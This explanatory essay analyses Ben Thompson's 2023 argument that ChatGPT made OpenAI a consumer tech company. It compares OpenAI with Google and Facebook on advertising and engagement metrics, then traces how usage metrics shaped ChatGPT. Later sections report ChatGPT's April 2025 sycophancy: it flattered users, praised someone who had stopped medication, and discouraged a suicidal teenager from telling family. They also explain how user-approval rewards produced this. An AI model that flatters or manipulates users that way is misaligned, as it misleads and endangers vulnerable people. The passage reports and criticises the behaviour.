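# Ben Thompson's "The Accidental Consumer Tech Company": OpenAI compared to Google and Facebook

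## What Thompson argued in March 2023

On March 28, 2023, the technology analyst Ben Thompson published *The Accidental Consumer Tech Company; ChatGPT, Meta, and Product-Market Fit* in Stratechery, a newsletter on the business and strategy of technology companies. Thompson argued that ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released four months earlier, had turned OpenAI from a research lab into a consumer technology company, whether or not anyone there had wanted that. He likened OpenAI to Google and contrasted it with Meta, which owns Facebook.

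Thompson, who has worked at Microsoft and at Automattic, the developer of WordPress.com, started Stratechery in 2013 and made it his full-time job in 2014. He publishes a free weekly article and sells the rest by subscription, at $12 a month according to Fortune's *Ben Thompson / Stratechery*. This piece was a subscriber Update that he made free. It was the strategic follow-up to *ChatGPT Gets a Computer*, which Stratechery had published the day before. On Stratechery's *About* page, Thompson says that he holds no individual stocks in the companies he covers and takes no consulting or speaking work from them.

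OpenAI was an unusual company in late 2022. Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and others had started it in 2015 as a nonprofit lab. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, Altman said they chose that structure because nobody expected a business and "the plan was to put out research papers." OpenAI's mission was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, and to spread its benefits widely. In 2019 it created a for-profit structure and took money from Microsoft because its researchers had concluded they needed to train much larger models.

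OpenAI sold access to its models through an API, an interface that let developers use the models in their own software and pay by usage. When OpenAI added ChatGPT to the API in early March 2023, it charged $0.002 for about 750 words of output, according to Platformer's *Winners and losers in the race to add AI*. The API business was modest before ChatGPT. Altman recalled that GPT-3, the first language model OpenAI sold through the API, supported real businesses only in copywriting.

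### The argument

Thompson begins with ChatGPT's growth to more than 100 million users within weeks, faster than any earlier consumer app. He had offered an explanation the previous December, in a passage that Gruber (2022) quoted: the underlying model was two years old, but ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and generating text yourself is different from reading samples of it.

Thompson thought OpenAI's culture was wrong for a consumer tech company. He cited his October 2022 interview with Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of the code-hosting site GitHub. Friedman had expected a wave of AI products and found hardly any, partly because AI startups were imitating OpenAI and pursuing citations instead of customers. The interview is weak evidence about OpenAI itself, since Friedman was mostly describing its imitators. Altman gave better evidence two years later, when he said that he had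 wanted to run an AGI research lab and "did not think" he was signing up for a big consumer internet company.

On March 23, 2023, OpenAI announced plugins, which let other companies connect their services to ChatGPT so that users could, for instance, look up restaurants on OpenTable, as Willison (2023) noted in *ChatGPT plugins*. Eleven outside plugins were available at launch, and a user could load three at a time. Thompson had ChatGPT fill a shopping cart on the grocery service Instacart. Plugins made ChatGPT a platform, meaning a product on which other companies build their own products, as developers build apps for a phone's operating system. Latent Space's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast episode from launch day, presented plugins as ChatGPT's "App Store" moment. Thompson cared more about OpenAI's change of mind. It was already clear from the usage figures that ChatGPT was a consumer hit,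 and he concluded from the plugins that OpenAI had accepted this.

Thompson explained the change with the investor Marc Andreessen's account of product-market fit, the state in which demand for a product is so strong that use grows without anyone pushing it. Andreessen held that the market matters more than the product or the team, because a good market "pulls product out of the startup." In OpenAI's case, Thompson wrote, the market pulled out the ambition to be a consumer company at all. For consumer companies, he reversed Andreessen's ranking and put the product first, because they depend on gaining users cheaply through word of mouth or network effects. A product has network effects when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, as a telephone does. Thompson conceded that ChatGPT "doesn't really have" network effects, apart from the feedback users supply, but wrote that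 it had word of mouth in "astronomical" quantity.

Thompson's next step concerns power and rests on a theory he had been developing since 2015, first laid out in Stratechery's *Aggregation Theory*. Before the internet, distributors profited by tying themselves to supply. A city newspaper, for example, controlled the printed page and its delivery, so it also produced the articles and sold advertising around them. The internet made digital goods free to distribute and removed most transaction costs. Suppliers became abundant, so companies competed for users instead. Thompson calls a company an Aggregator if it wins users directly with a better product and so gains power over the suppliers who want to reach them. More suppliers then improve the product, which brings more users. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*, Collison gave the example of Booking.com, which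 is a much bigger company than any hotel chain.

Thompson applied the same sequence to ChatGPT. People choose it freely, which gives OpenAI control of demand. Its large number of users makes a platform possible, and the platform gives OpenAI power over the companies that plug into it. Thompson suggested that OpenAI might charge for that power by auctioning the default plugin place in a category, "using the knowledge it gains about users." Expedia and Kayak, both among the first eleven companies with plugins, could then bid to be the default for flight searches. Thompson presented this as a possibility and did not claim inside knowledge of a plan.

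Thompson argued that if ChatGPT is OpenAI's main business, the API hurts it by using GPUs, the scarce chips that run the models, that ChatGPT could use. Offering an API also commits a company to supporting old versions for years. OpenAI had just withdrawn the API for Codex, its code-writing model, though after an outcry Altman promised to preserve it for researchers. Thompson wrote that OpenAI "didn't go far enough" in cutting back its API, at least from a "cold-blooded" business view.

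Thompson mentions OpenAI's mission only once, in a sardonic aside on the Codex episode, where he guessed that keeping the API open to researchers fitted "whatever remains of OpenAI's mission." He makes no argument about safety in the article and doesn't ask how a mass-market product might affect a lab's caution. Nor does he mention that OpenAI described plugins as designed with "safety as a core principle," a line from the company's announcement that appears in Eponymous Pickle's *Plugins to be Added to ChatGPT, to Create a Platform* (2023), a repost of VentureBeat's report. He had touched on AI risk, though not in connection with OpenAI's incentives, the day before in Stratechery's free article, where he found the prospect "rather scary." There he quoted the inventor Jeff Hawkins, who holds that a machine's model of the world comes with no goals of its own, and replied "we shall see."

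### Google as the likeness, Meta as the contrast

Thompson compared OpenAI to Google and Facebook for different reasons, and Google is the company ChatGPT most reminded him of. Google's search engine was better than anything else available, so word spread even though two university students had made it. People likewise found their way to ChatGPT even though it had no app in March 2023. Thompson's evidence that OpenAI had the best product was slight, an impression from trying a comparison tool that Friedman had built, but his argument rests mostly on the usage figures. The comparison applies much more to how the two companies gained users than to how they deal with suppliers, since Google sends people to other companies' pages and ChatGPT in early 2023 mostly wrote its own answers.

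Thompson contrasted OpenAI, which had stumbled into owning a platform, with Meta. He wrote that nobody in technology wanted a platform more than Mark Zuckerberg, though Thompson had argued since 2013 that smartphones helped Facebook by forcing it to settle for advertising. Zuckerberg kept trying to build a platform through hardware. Reality Labs, Meta's virtual and augmented reality division, lost more in 2022 than OpenAI had raised in its whole existence, although Thompson acknowledged that Microsoft had given OpenAI massive discounts on computing. OpenAI got its platform in four months. It also had a subscription business that Thompson had heard was at a nine-figure run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year). He explained OpenAI's success by saying that most people use computers as a means to something else, so they want an assistant that helps them more than a headset that immerses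 them.

Thompson used Facebook differently in the 2025 Stratechery interview, where he told Altman that it was OpenAI's real predecessor because it was the last company to acquire users organically on such a scale. Anyone who cites Thompson for the view that OpenAI resembles Facebook is relying on that later remark, since the 2023 article hardly supports it.

### How accidental was it?

In the same interview, Altman described a launch that was less accidental than the title suggests. People at OpenAI had talked about building a chatbot before the API existed but held off because the models were not good enough. Then they noticed developers chatting for fun with the models in the Playground, a page meant for testing. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model, in about August 2022 and planned to launch a chatbot with it.

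OpenAI's staff had grown used to GPT-4 and feared that nobody would care about a chatbot running on the weaker GPT-3.5. But Altman and a few others worried that releasing GPT-4 and a chat window together would feel to the public like a machine passing the Turing test (a test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation). They wanted to release the two separately. Most colleagues disagreed, and many expected a flop, but Altman decided to go ahead with a "research preview" before the holidays. The team proposed calling it "Chat with GPT 3.5." Altman refused, and they settled on "ChatGPT" within a day of release.

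Altman expected ChatGPT to do well, but he says nobody foresaw how well. Each day a surge of users broke the servers, and each night traffic fell and people at OpenAI said the craze was over. The next day's peak was then higher. By the fifth day Altman recognized the pattern from startups he had advised. He also thinks it was better for the company to launch with a model weaker than GPT-4, which would have drawn even more people during the six months OpenAI took to grow from "basically not a company" into a large one.

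So OpenAI intended to make a product but did not plan for its scale. Altman says OpenAI already knew, once GPT-3 was on sale, that it had to be a company with products, which makes the lab of 2022 somewhat more commercial than Thompson suggests. This is a chief executive's recollection more than two years later, and he is unsure of some dates, but he had little to gain from admitting that most of his colleagues misjudged the product. His account is also consistent with Thompson's main claim, that people who had joined a research lab found themselves running a consumer tech company.

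### Was ChatGPT an Aggregator?

This is the weakest step because of how Thompson himself defines an Aggregator. In Stratechery's *Defining Aggregators* (2017), he listed three traits and wrote that a company lacking any one of them is not an Aggregator, however successful it is. An Aggregator must have a direct relationship with its users, serve each additional user at no extra cost, and run a network in which users attract suppliers and suppliers attract more users, so that winning the next user gets cheaper over time.

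ChatGPT clearly had the direct relationship with users, but it did not have the zero cost. Thompson's case against the API depends on that cost, because if answering one more question were free, developers' requests could not leave ChatGPT short of GPUs. The article therefore relies on GPUs being scarce in one half and on their cost being negligible in the other. A critic quoted on Stratechery had already objected that Thompson presents zero costs as a description of how the internet actually works. The problem has persisted, and in May 2026 Stratechery ran an interview with Thompson on what a shortage of computing power implies for the theory.

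ChatGPT barely had a network in March 2023. Nearly all of its value came from a model OpenAI had trained itself, and Thompson had written in 2017 that a business which creates its value in-house is generally not an Aggregator. His admission about network effects amounts to the same thing. The best defense of his claim is timing, since his theory has always put the superior product first and the suppliers second, and the plugins were five days old. On that reading, ChatGPT was a candidate to become an Aggregator, and it was premature to write that it "needless to say, is an Aggregator".

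A reply the same week, Every's *OpenAI*, gave reasons to doubt that OpenAI would succeed. Any rival model could use a plugin written for ChatGPT, whereas an iPhone app runs only on an iPhone. The reply compared OpenAI's position to Apple's in podcasting, where Apple set the format but anyone can build an app that reads it. This objection is weaker than it looks, because websites are open to every search engine too, and Google is still Thompson's model Aggregator. Google's power comes from its hold on users. Every's stronger objection is that language models take text in and give text out, so an equally good rival would be easy to swap in. Without a network effect, OpenAI's hold on its users depended on staying better than rivals, or on habit.

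OpenAI later discontinued plugins and launched custom GPTs, which are tailored versions of ChatGPT (note added to Wolfram, 2023, *ChatGPT Gets Its “Wolfram Superpowers”!*). Thompson kept the theory, and in September 2026 a summary on Stratechery called AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, "the ultimate Aggregators."

### Predictions and advice

The article contains several forecasts that later events can check, some of them heavily hedged:

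- ChatGPT is on its way to being the next major consumer technology platform.
- Many more plugins will come, and the limit of three at a time will go.
- OpenAI could sell default plugin places by auction.
- The web-browsing plugin, which OpenAI had withdrawn days after launch, will return.
- OpenAI will probably keep its API, "at least not for now" killing it.
- Microsoft's search engine Bing might not gain the market share Microsoft hopes for, because ChatGPT already has consumers' attention.
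- Microsoft and OpenAI, which now compete for the same users, will perhaps cooperate more than they fight.

Thompson advised OpenAI to stop spending staff time and chips on APIs that other companies depend on. He suggested that startups building on OpenAI's API consider buying the same models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, because Microsoft built its monopoly on supporting old interfaces forever. Every's writer thought an API shutdown "incredibly unlikely" and noted that Thompson did not expect one soon either. For years afterward, Thompson urged OpenAI to concentrate on ChatGPT. In December 2025, he wrote that he had eventually conceded the point about giving up the enterprise business, and complained that OpenAI still lacked focus (quoted in Reece, 2025).

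## How advertising shaped Google and Facebook

Google and Facebook paid for their growth with advertising, though Thompson said little about this in his 2023 article. The founders of both companies had described other aims, and there is a long public record of what happened afterward.

### Google

Google's founders distrusted advertising before they started the company. As doctoral students at Stanford, Brin and Page (1998) described their prototype in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* and added an appendix on "mixed motives." One of the prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. Brin and Page wrote that a search engine that sold phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They expected any search engine funded by advertising to favor advertisers over users.

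Brin and Page worried most about bias that nobody could see. A search engine called OpenText had reportedly caused an uproar by selling top places in its results. But a search company could quietly raise the scores of friendly firms a little and lower those of competitors. They also described a major search engine that failed to return an airline's home page when people searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad on that search, which a better engine would have made unnecessary. Brin and Page conceded that sellers with something new would always have an honest reason to advertise, but they still thought it "crucial" to have a transparent search engine in the academic world.

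Google instead became a company and started earning money from search less than two years after its public launch, as Stratechery's *Google, Nvidia, and OpenAI* notes. Search ads are contextual advertising because Google chooses them based on what the user is searching for at that moment. Someone who types "running shoes" has shown an interest in them, so Google can sell a valuable ad while knowing almost nothing else about the person. Advertisers bid on search terms and pay when someone clicks. From 2002, Google ranked ads by the bid multiplied by the expected click rate. A shop that bids $1 and gets clicks from 3% of searchers (3 cents per search) therefore beats one that bids $2 and gets clicks from 1% (2 cents per search).

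This design addressed part of the 1998 objection, since irrelevant ads lost the auction and Google labeled the ads and kept them apart from the results. It did not solve the problem in the airline example. Thompson, who likes advertising, made the same complaint in his January 2026 Stratechery interview with Collison. He said companies have to buy ads on their own names because a competitor will if they don't, so Google gets paid for clicks they would probably have gotten anyway.

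In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in search text ads, largely by paying Apple and others to make Google the default. Israel's slides for *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* quote Mehta's findings that Google had profitably raised ad prices well above the competitive level and had made the ads worse for advertisers. Google gave advertisers less information about the searches that triggered their ads and stopped letting them opt out of keyword matching, which shows an ad on searches related to the term the advertiser chose.

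Those are harms to advertisers. On quality for users, the ruling called Google's search engine the best in the industry, and it did not find that advertising had made the results worse. It did find that Google could have let them get worse, citing a 2020 internal study which indicated that Google would lose no search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse.

Emails in the trial record relate more directly to the founders' worry. In early 2019, with search revenue behind target, Google's advertising executives pressed to increase the number of searches. Ben Gomes, then head of search, objected that his team was getting too close to the money. He pointed out that Google could easily raise the number of searches by hurting users, for example by turning off spelling correction so that people had to search again. The emails don't show that Google did anything like this, and Google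 denies that its ad systems affect its ordinary results.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive default deals and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals, but let it keep paying for placement. On appeal, the government wants the court to stop Google from sharing ad revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the whole verdict thrown out and argues that it competed on the merits, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). They jointly asked for oral argument as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

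### Facebook

When Facebook filed to go public in February 2012, Zuckerberg wrote to investors that he had originally created it for a "social mission," to make the world more open and connected, rather than to be a company. He said Facebook made money to build better services, not the other way round. Advertising supplied 85% of its revenue in 2011.

Facebook's ads are mostly profile-based, meaning the company chooses them using what it has learned about a user over time. People scrolling through a feed have not asked for anything, so Facebook uses their activity on its own apps and on other companies' sites to predict what they might want. Thompson said in the Stratechery interview that an advertiser tells Facebook a new customer is worth $10, and Facebook finds customers at about that price. Facebook benefits more than a search business does from every extra minute of scrolling, which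 makes room for more ads, and from every extra fact about the user, which improves its predictions.

Thompson credits smartphones with pushing Facebook fully into this model. On desktop computers, outside games and a payment system ran inside Facebook. On a phone, Apple or Google owns the operating system and Facebook is one app among many, which ended Zuckerberg's platform plan. Thompson argues that this freed the company, telling Collison that "Apple saved Facebook from itself." A platform lets other companies' products take over the screen, while an advertising business wants the screen for itself. On phones, Facebook could fill the whole screen with an ad every few seconds without users minding much.

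The figures support a weaker version of this claim. At the time of the 2012 filing, Facebook earned almost nothing from phones, and by the end of 2013 they brought in more than half of its ad revenue. But Facebook was already an advertising company, and phones ruled out the alternative and made its ads far more lucrative.

Facebook's record on user trust begins before the phone ads and is not only about advertising. In 2009, after a revolt over its terms of service, Facebook promised users a vote on policy changes, binding if 30% of them took part. In late 2012 it proposed to abolish the votes and to allow itself to share data with companies it owned, such as Instagram. About 670,000 people voted, nearly nine in ten of them against, but the threshold was around 300 million, so Facebook went ahead. That threshold was too high for the votes to restrain Facebook, which had little to lose by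 keeping or abolishing them.

In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, charged that Facebook had made information public after users had set it as private, and had shared personal data with advertisers after promising not to. Facebook settled and accepted an order to stop misleading people about privacy. In 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order. The FTC alleged that Facebook had asked for phone numbers to secure accounts and then used them for advertising. Another charge concerned apps that collected data about their users' friends, which is how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of people. The data collection by apps resulted from Zuckerberg wanting Facebook to be a platform, so advertising was not to blame for every privacy failure.

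The best-documented product decision is Facebook's 2018 change to its feed. Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favor "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over passive viewing, and predicted that people would spend less time on the site as a result. Staff had also worried that users were posting and commenting less. The new system scored each post by the responses it was likely to draw. In the version Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described in the Wall Street Journal in 2021, based on internal documents, a like was worth one point, a plain reshare five and a substantial comment 30.

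Angry posts draw a lot of comments. Facebook's own researchers warned that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and that publishers and political parties were turning toward outrage because it now did better on Facebook. One Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. Staff proposed removing the extra weight that the ranking gave to posts likely to be reshared down long chains. Zuckerberg allowed this for political and health content in 2020 but, according to an internal memo, would not extend it if that would materially reduce interactions. Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which is true, but its researchers had made a narrower claim.

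Meta went on trial in Oakland on August 18, 2026, partly over how it designed its products. In 2023, 29 states had sued the company in federal court, alleging that it built features to hook children, hid the harm and collected data on under-13s without their parents' consent. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that Meta put profit before safety and designed its products around how often and how long people used them, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Meta settled on August 26, after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun defending the company's record but before Zuckerberg testified. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal the same day.

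Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and $5 billion more if other large platforms adopt comparable protections, according to Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Its revenue in 2025 alone was $201 billion. The changes to the product may matter more. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists these terms for users under 18:

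- a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift;
- no notifications at night or during school hours by default;
- no visible counts of likes;
- the option of a feed that no algorithm has personalized.

An independent auditor will check compliance. Nearly every item on the list turns off something that increases use. The daily limit drops to one hour if other platforms agree to similar terms, presumably because a company that acted alone would lose teenagers to its rivals. Because Meta settled, no jury decided whether the states' account was right. Thompson thought the deal made sense for all parties but had "conflicted reactions," according to the weekly summary by Thompson and Sharp.

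Courts have been much less willing to change the companies' structure. After a separate case over Google's advertising technology, US antitrust agencies had lost all three of their attempts to break up a major technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

### From a metric to a product

Google and Facebook both went through the same process, which doesn't require anyone to want users to be worse off. An ad-funded service's revenue is roughly its users times visits per user, ads per visit, and the price of an ad. A single team can't easily change the total, so managers give it one part to improve, such as searches per user or comments per post. The parts that measure how often and how long people use a product are called engagement.

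The team then tries out changes with A/B tests, which give different versions of the product to different users and compare what they do. If an extra notification brings 0.5% more people back the next day, the team ships it. Large companies run thousands of these tests. Each change is small and supported by data, but the team has no measure of what the metric leaves out, such as regret, lost sleep, or a gradual loss of trust, to weigh against the gain. Over some years, these changes add up to a product built around the metric, and an employee who objects has to argue that a harm it doesn't capture might outweigh a measured improvement. Gomes was in that position in 2019, as were the researchers who studied the feed in 2018.

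The metric the company picks matters a great deal. In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), Henning Hohnhold and colleagues at Google reported that ordinary tests were too short to capture an important effect: people who see many bad ads learn to ignore all ads. They ran longer experiments, and the results led Google to halve the number of ads in mobile search. They estimated that this would raise the company's revenue in the long run. Google could do this because users ignoring ads eventually reduced its own revenue. Harm to other people, or to users who keep coming back anyway, would not have shown up in that revenue.

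The 2018 feed change is harder to blame on advertising alone. Facebook chose a metric that sounded better for people than time spent, and accepted less use in the short run. The trouble came from optimizing hard for a crude measure of what people valued, which a subscription business can also do. Advertising gives a company another reason to continue after it has been warned about the problem.

### The defense

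Thompson's first argument for advertising is that it gives the richest and poorest users the same search engine. He told Collison in the Stratechery interview that equal access matters even more for AI, where the free version is much worse than the paid one. Ads also help small sellers of odd products find the few people who want them. People say they dislike targeted ads, but he thinks their behavior is better evidence than their complaints, and given the choice they would rather see ads than pay.

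Thompson similarly argues in Stratechery that Google's power comes from its users, billions of whom choose it again every day even though they could leave with one click. He regards Google's payments to Apple as a result of that popularity, not its cause. Judge Mehta accepted that Google was the better product but still found that the payments mattered, since about half of US searches went through defaults covered by Google's contracts.

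In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks. People typically asked for around $100, a substantial sum, which suggests that they valued the service. Yet those who left reported being slightly happier, and they used Facebook less afterward. Daily use is good evidence that people get something from a product, but weaker evidence that they would choose to use it as much on reflection. That evidence is weaker still for children, the subject of the 2026 settlement.

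### Where a chatbot differs

Search engines and feeds mostly rank things that other people made, so a search user who suspects the first result can look at the second. A chatbot composes one answer, and the reader can't see which products or arguments it left out. Thompson notes in Stratechery that these answers are unique to each user. That makes the slight, hidden bias Brin and Page feared harder to catch, because two people who compare answers will find differences even when there is no bias. Outsiders can still test a chatbot by asking it the same question thousands of times, but ordinary users won't do this.

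People also tell a chatbot things they would not type into a search box, about their health, their marriage or their debts, and they explain the circumstances. This makes the distinction between contextual and profile-based advertising less clear, since a single long conversation reveals both what someone wants now and what they are like. The ads could also appear outside the chatbot. Thompson suggested to Collison that Google might do best to keep ads out of Gemini, its chatbot, forever and use what it learns there to target ads on YouTube and in search.

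However, every chatbot answer uses scarce computing power, while showing one more post costs Facebook almost nothing. A subscriber who chats all day is less profitable than one who pays the same flat fee and chats a little, so a company that relies on subscriptions has some reason not to maximize use. Ads weaken that reason because each extra conversation can then bring in money as well as cost it.

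The older products had no real counterpart to training. Facebook could change which posts people saw but not what their friends wrote, whereas a chatbot company can change how its model talks. If the company turns users' approval into a reward signal (a score used in training to make a model more likely to give higher-rated answers), that approval affects the model's tone, its advice and how readily it disagrees in every conversation. Training can also remove a bad habit once the company has noticed it and decided that fixing it is worth the effect on its metrics.

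## How user metrics came to shape ChatGPT, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023, a few months after the launch. It hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to count users by the hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, a product manager who had come from Dropbox and Instacart and became head of ChatGPT in 2025, recalled that this "was controversial at the time." Researchers at OpenAI judged their work by how impressive its demonstrations were, and asked why it would matter whether people used the product.

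Turley's account appears in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). They interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some anonymously. The company was unprepared to run a consumer product and hired thousands of people, many from companies that make money by keeping users at a screen. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure of ChatGPT's success.

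Some staff had seen the danger in this years earlier. In 2020, Replika, an app for creating AI friends, ran on OpenAI's API, and many of its users fell in love with their chatbots. When Replika started charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to cope with depression or suicidal feelings. Some OpenAI employees thought the company should not supply the app, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the later harm to ChatGPT users had been foreseen.

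### The board and the departures

OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was responsible for holding the company to its mission, fired Altman on November 17, 2023. There is little evidence that the firing came from a clash between safety and product, though it can look that way. After Altman returned, a committee of the board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the decision. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the board fired Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

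Two of the directors who fired Altman also stress trust. Helen Toner had co-written a paper that rated the safety approach of Anthropic, a rival lab, above OpenAI's. She said Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, according to Fortune (2024). Natasha McCauley gave evidence in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She listed resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. But she also doubted that the board still had meaningful oversight of the for-profit business as the stakes for safety were about to rise. Trust and safety were connected, since a board can't check how careful a company is if it can't believe the chief executive.

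Altman returned five days after his dismissal, following employee protests, as Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* recounts, and McCauley and another independent director left. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not uphold the decision against staff opposition. The jury in Musk's case sided with OpenAI in May 2026, and Musk plans to appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

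In May 2024, Jan Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever resigned from OpenAI, and the company disbanded the superalignment team they had led, which worked on how to control AI smarter than humans. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that their safety work had to keep up with each new model and that they were willing to delay releases to meet their safety standards. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August.

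Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI readiness at OpenAI until the company dissolved her team at the end of 2024, testified in Musk's case that she had watched OpenAI turn from research toward commercial products. All of these people had lost an argument inside the company, which is a reason for some caution, but their accounts are similar. The superalignment and readiness teams mostly studied the risks of more powerful future systems. Their departure is evidence of OpenAI's priorities, but it doesn't directly explain ChatGPT's much more ordinary failure in 2025.

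### A billion users or the best model

Thompson explained the departures differently. In the March 2025 interview on Stratechery, he told Altman that OpenAI's staff had never meant to join a consumer business, and that anyone who wanted that could have gone to Facebook. Altman, who had wanted to run a research lab himself, did not dispute it. He remembered telling his partner in the first weeks after ChatGPT's launch that its success was "really bad."

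Thompson's explanation fits Campbell better than it fits Leike, who objected to how OpenAI divided its attention and chips. But a hit product causes both problems. Thompson argued in 2023 that the API took scarce chips from ChatGPT, and long-term safety research also needs chips.

Thompson also asked which would be worth more in five years, a site with a billion daily users or the best model. Altman chose the site. He expected all but the most advanced models to become cheap and interchangeable fairly quickly. He still counted the best research as one source of value, alongside cheap computing and the "giant Internet company" he wanted to build. On this view, whether people return to ChatGPT matters at least as much as the model's quality. A month later, OpenAI had to choose between its usage figures and the judgment of its own testers.

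### The April 2025 update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a tendency called sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the training behind the update.

To update a model, OpenAI starts from one that has already learned to predict text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts and learns from the scores that reward signals give its answers. The signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. How OpenAI weights these signals strongly affects the model's behavior.

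Giving more weight to what users like can lead a model to flatter them, even if nobody decides that it should. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for how much users like it, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.66. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65.

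For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong. But people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Anthropic found in 2023 that models trained to imitate human preferences often favored a convincing sycophantic answer over an accurate one, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) notes. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down.

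Engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH also had to pass a "vibe check," in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had no test that measured sycophancy before a release, though it had instructed the model in writing to avoid sycophancy and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. So OpenAI had to weigh HH's good metrics against the team's impression. It released HH, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

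OpenAI's account and the Times investigation mostly agree, but they differ on two important points. OpenAI wrote that early users "liked" the model, and it mentioned usage patterns only in a general description of its A/B tests. The Times reported that daily return was one of the results that made HH stand out. OpenAI also wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, but three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. These statements could both be true if the discussion never became a formal objection, but the warning is much clearer in the Times account.

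Users noticed the flattery at once. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe," ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Another wrote about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT said it was proud of them. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday. Complaints drove this decision, but user feedback had also helped to cause the problem, because people will click thumbs-up on a flattering answer even if they dislike a product that flatters everyone.

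But the rollback did not get rid of sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which Altman had also described as "too sycophant-y and annoying." It did not go back further because an older version, though less flattering, would have been worse at math, science and coding. GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April, had begun discussing it with ChatGPT in March, weeks before HH came out. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family.

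OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its testers' judgment and, in some cases, let volunteers try models early. Its most important promise was to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch, even when the A/B test results looked good. It also said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That is a better target than clicks, but someone growing dependent on a chatbot may be very satisfied with it for months.

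### What OpenAI knew about its heaviest users

A month before the April update, OpenAI had evidence that heavy use of ChatGPT can be a bad sign. The evidence came from two studies its researchers did with the MIT Media Lab on how ChatGPT affects people's emotional lives, which the company had not studied before.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open conversations. People who used ChatGPT more each day ended the month lonelier, socialized less, and showed more emotional dependence and compulsive use, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels.

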